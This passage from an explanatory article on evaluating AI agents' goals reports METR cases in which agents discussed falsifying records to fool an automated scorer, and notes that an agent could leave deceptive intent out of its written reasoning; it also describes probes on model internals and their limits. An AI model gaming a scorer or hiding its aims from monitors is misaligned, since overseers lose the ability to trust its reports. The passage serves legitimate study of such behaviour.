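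If so, the reasoning is more credible than the agents' messages, which they wrote to influence one another. Agents that discuss cheating openly probably aren't writing to please a scorer, but they may not have written down everything that influenced them. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed falsifying their records always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an agent that wanted to deceive people might have left this out of its reasoning as well.

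Researchers can also look for goals inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with the same difficulty as Everitt and colleagues, that an agent may fail because it lacks ability. In its tests, an agent coped well with changes to its environment that didn't make the task harder, but irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then looked for information about the goal before and after the agent had reasoned, using probes, which are simple programs trained to extract particular information from a model's internal activity.

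A probe doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to write. But a model may carry information about a goal without acting on it, so finding that information doesn't prove that the model is pursuing the goal. Researchers also have to decide what a probe should look for before they train it, which makes it hard to discover a goal that nobody has thought of.
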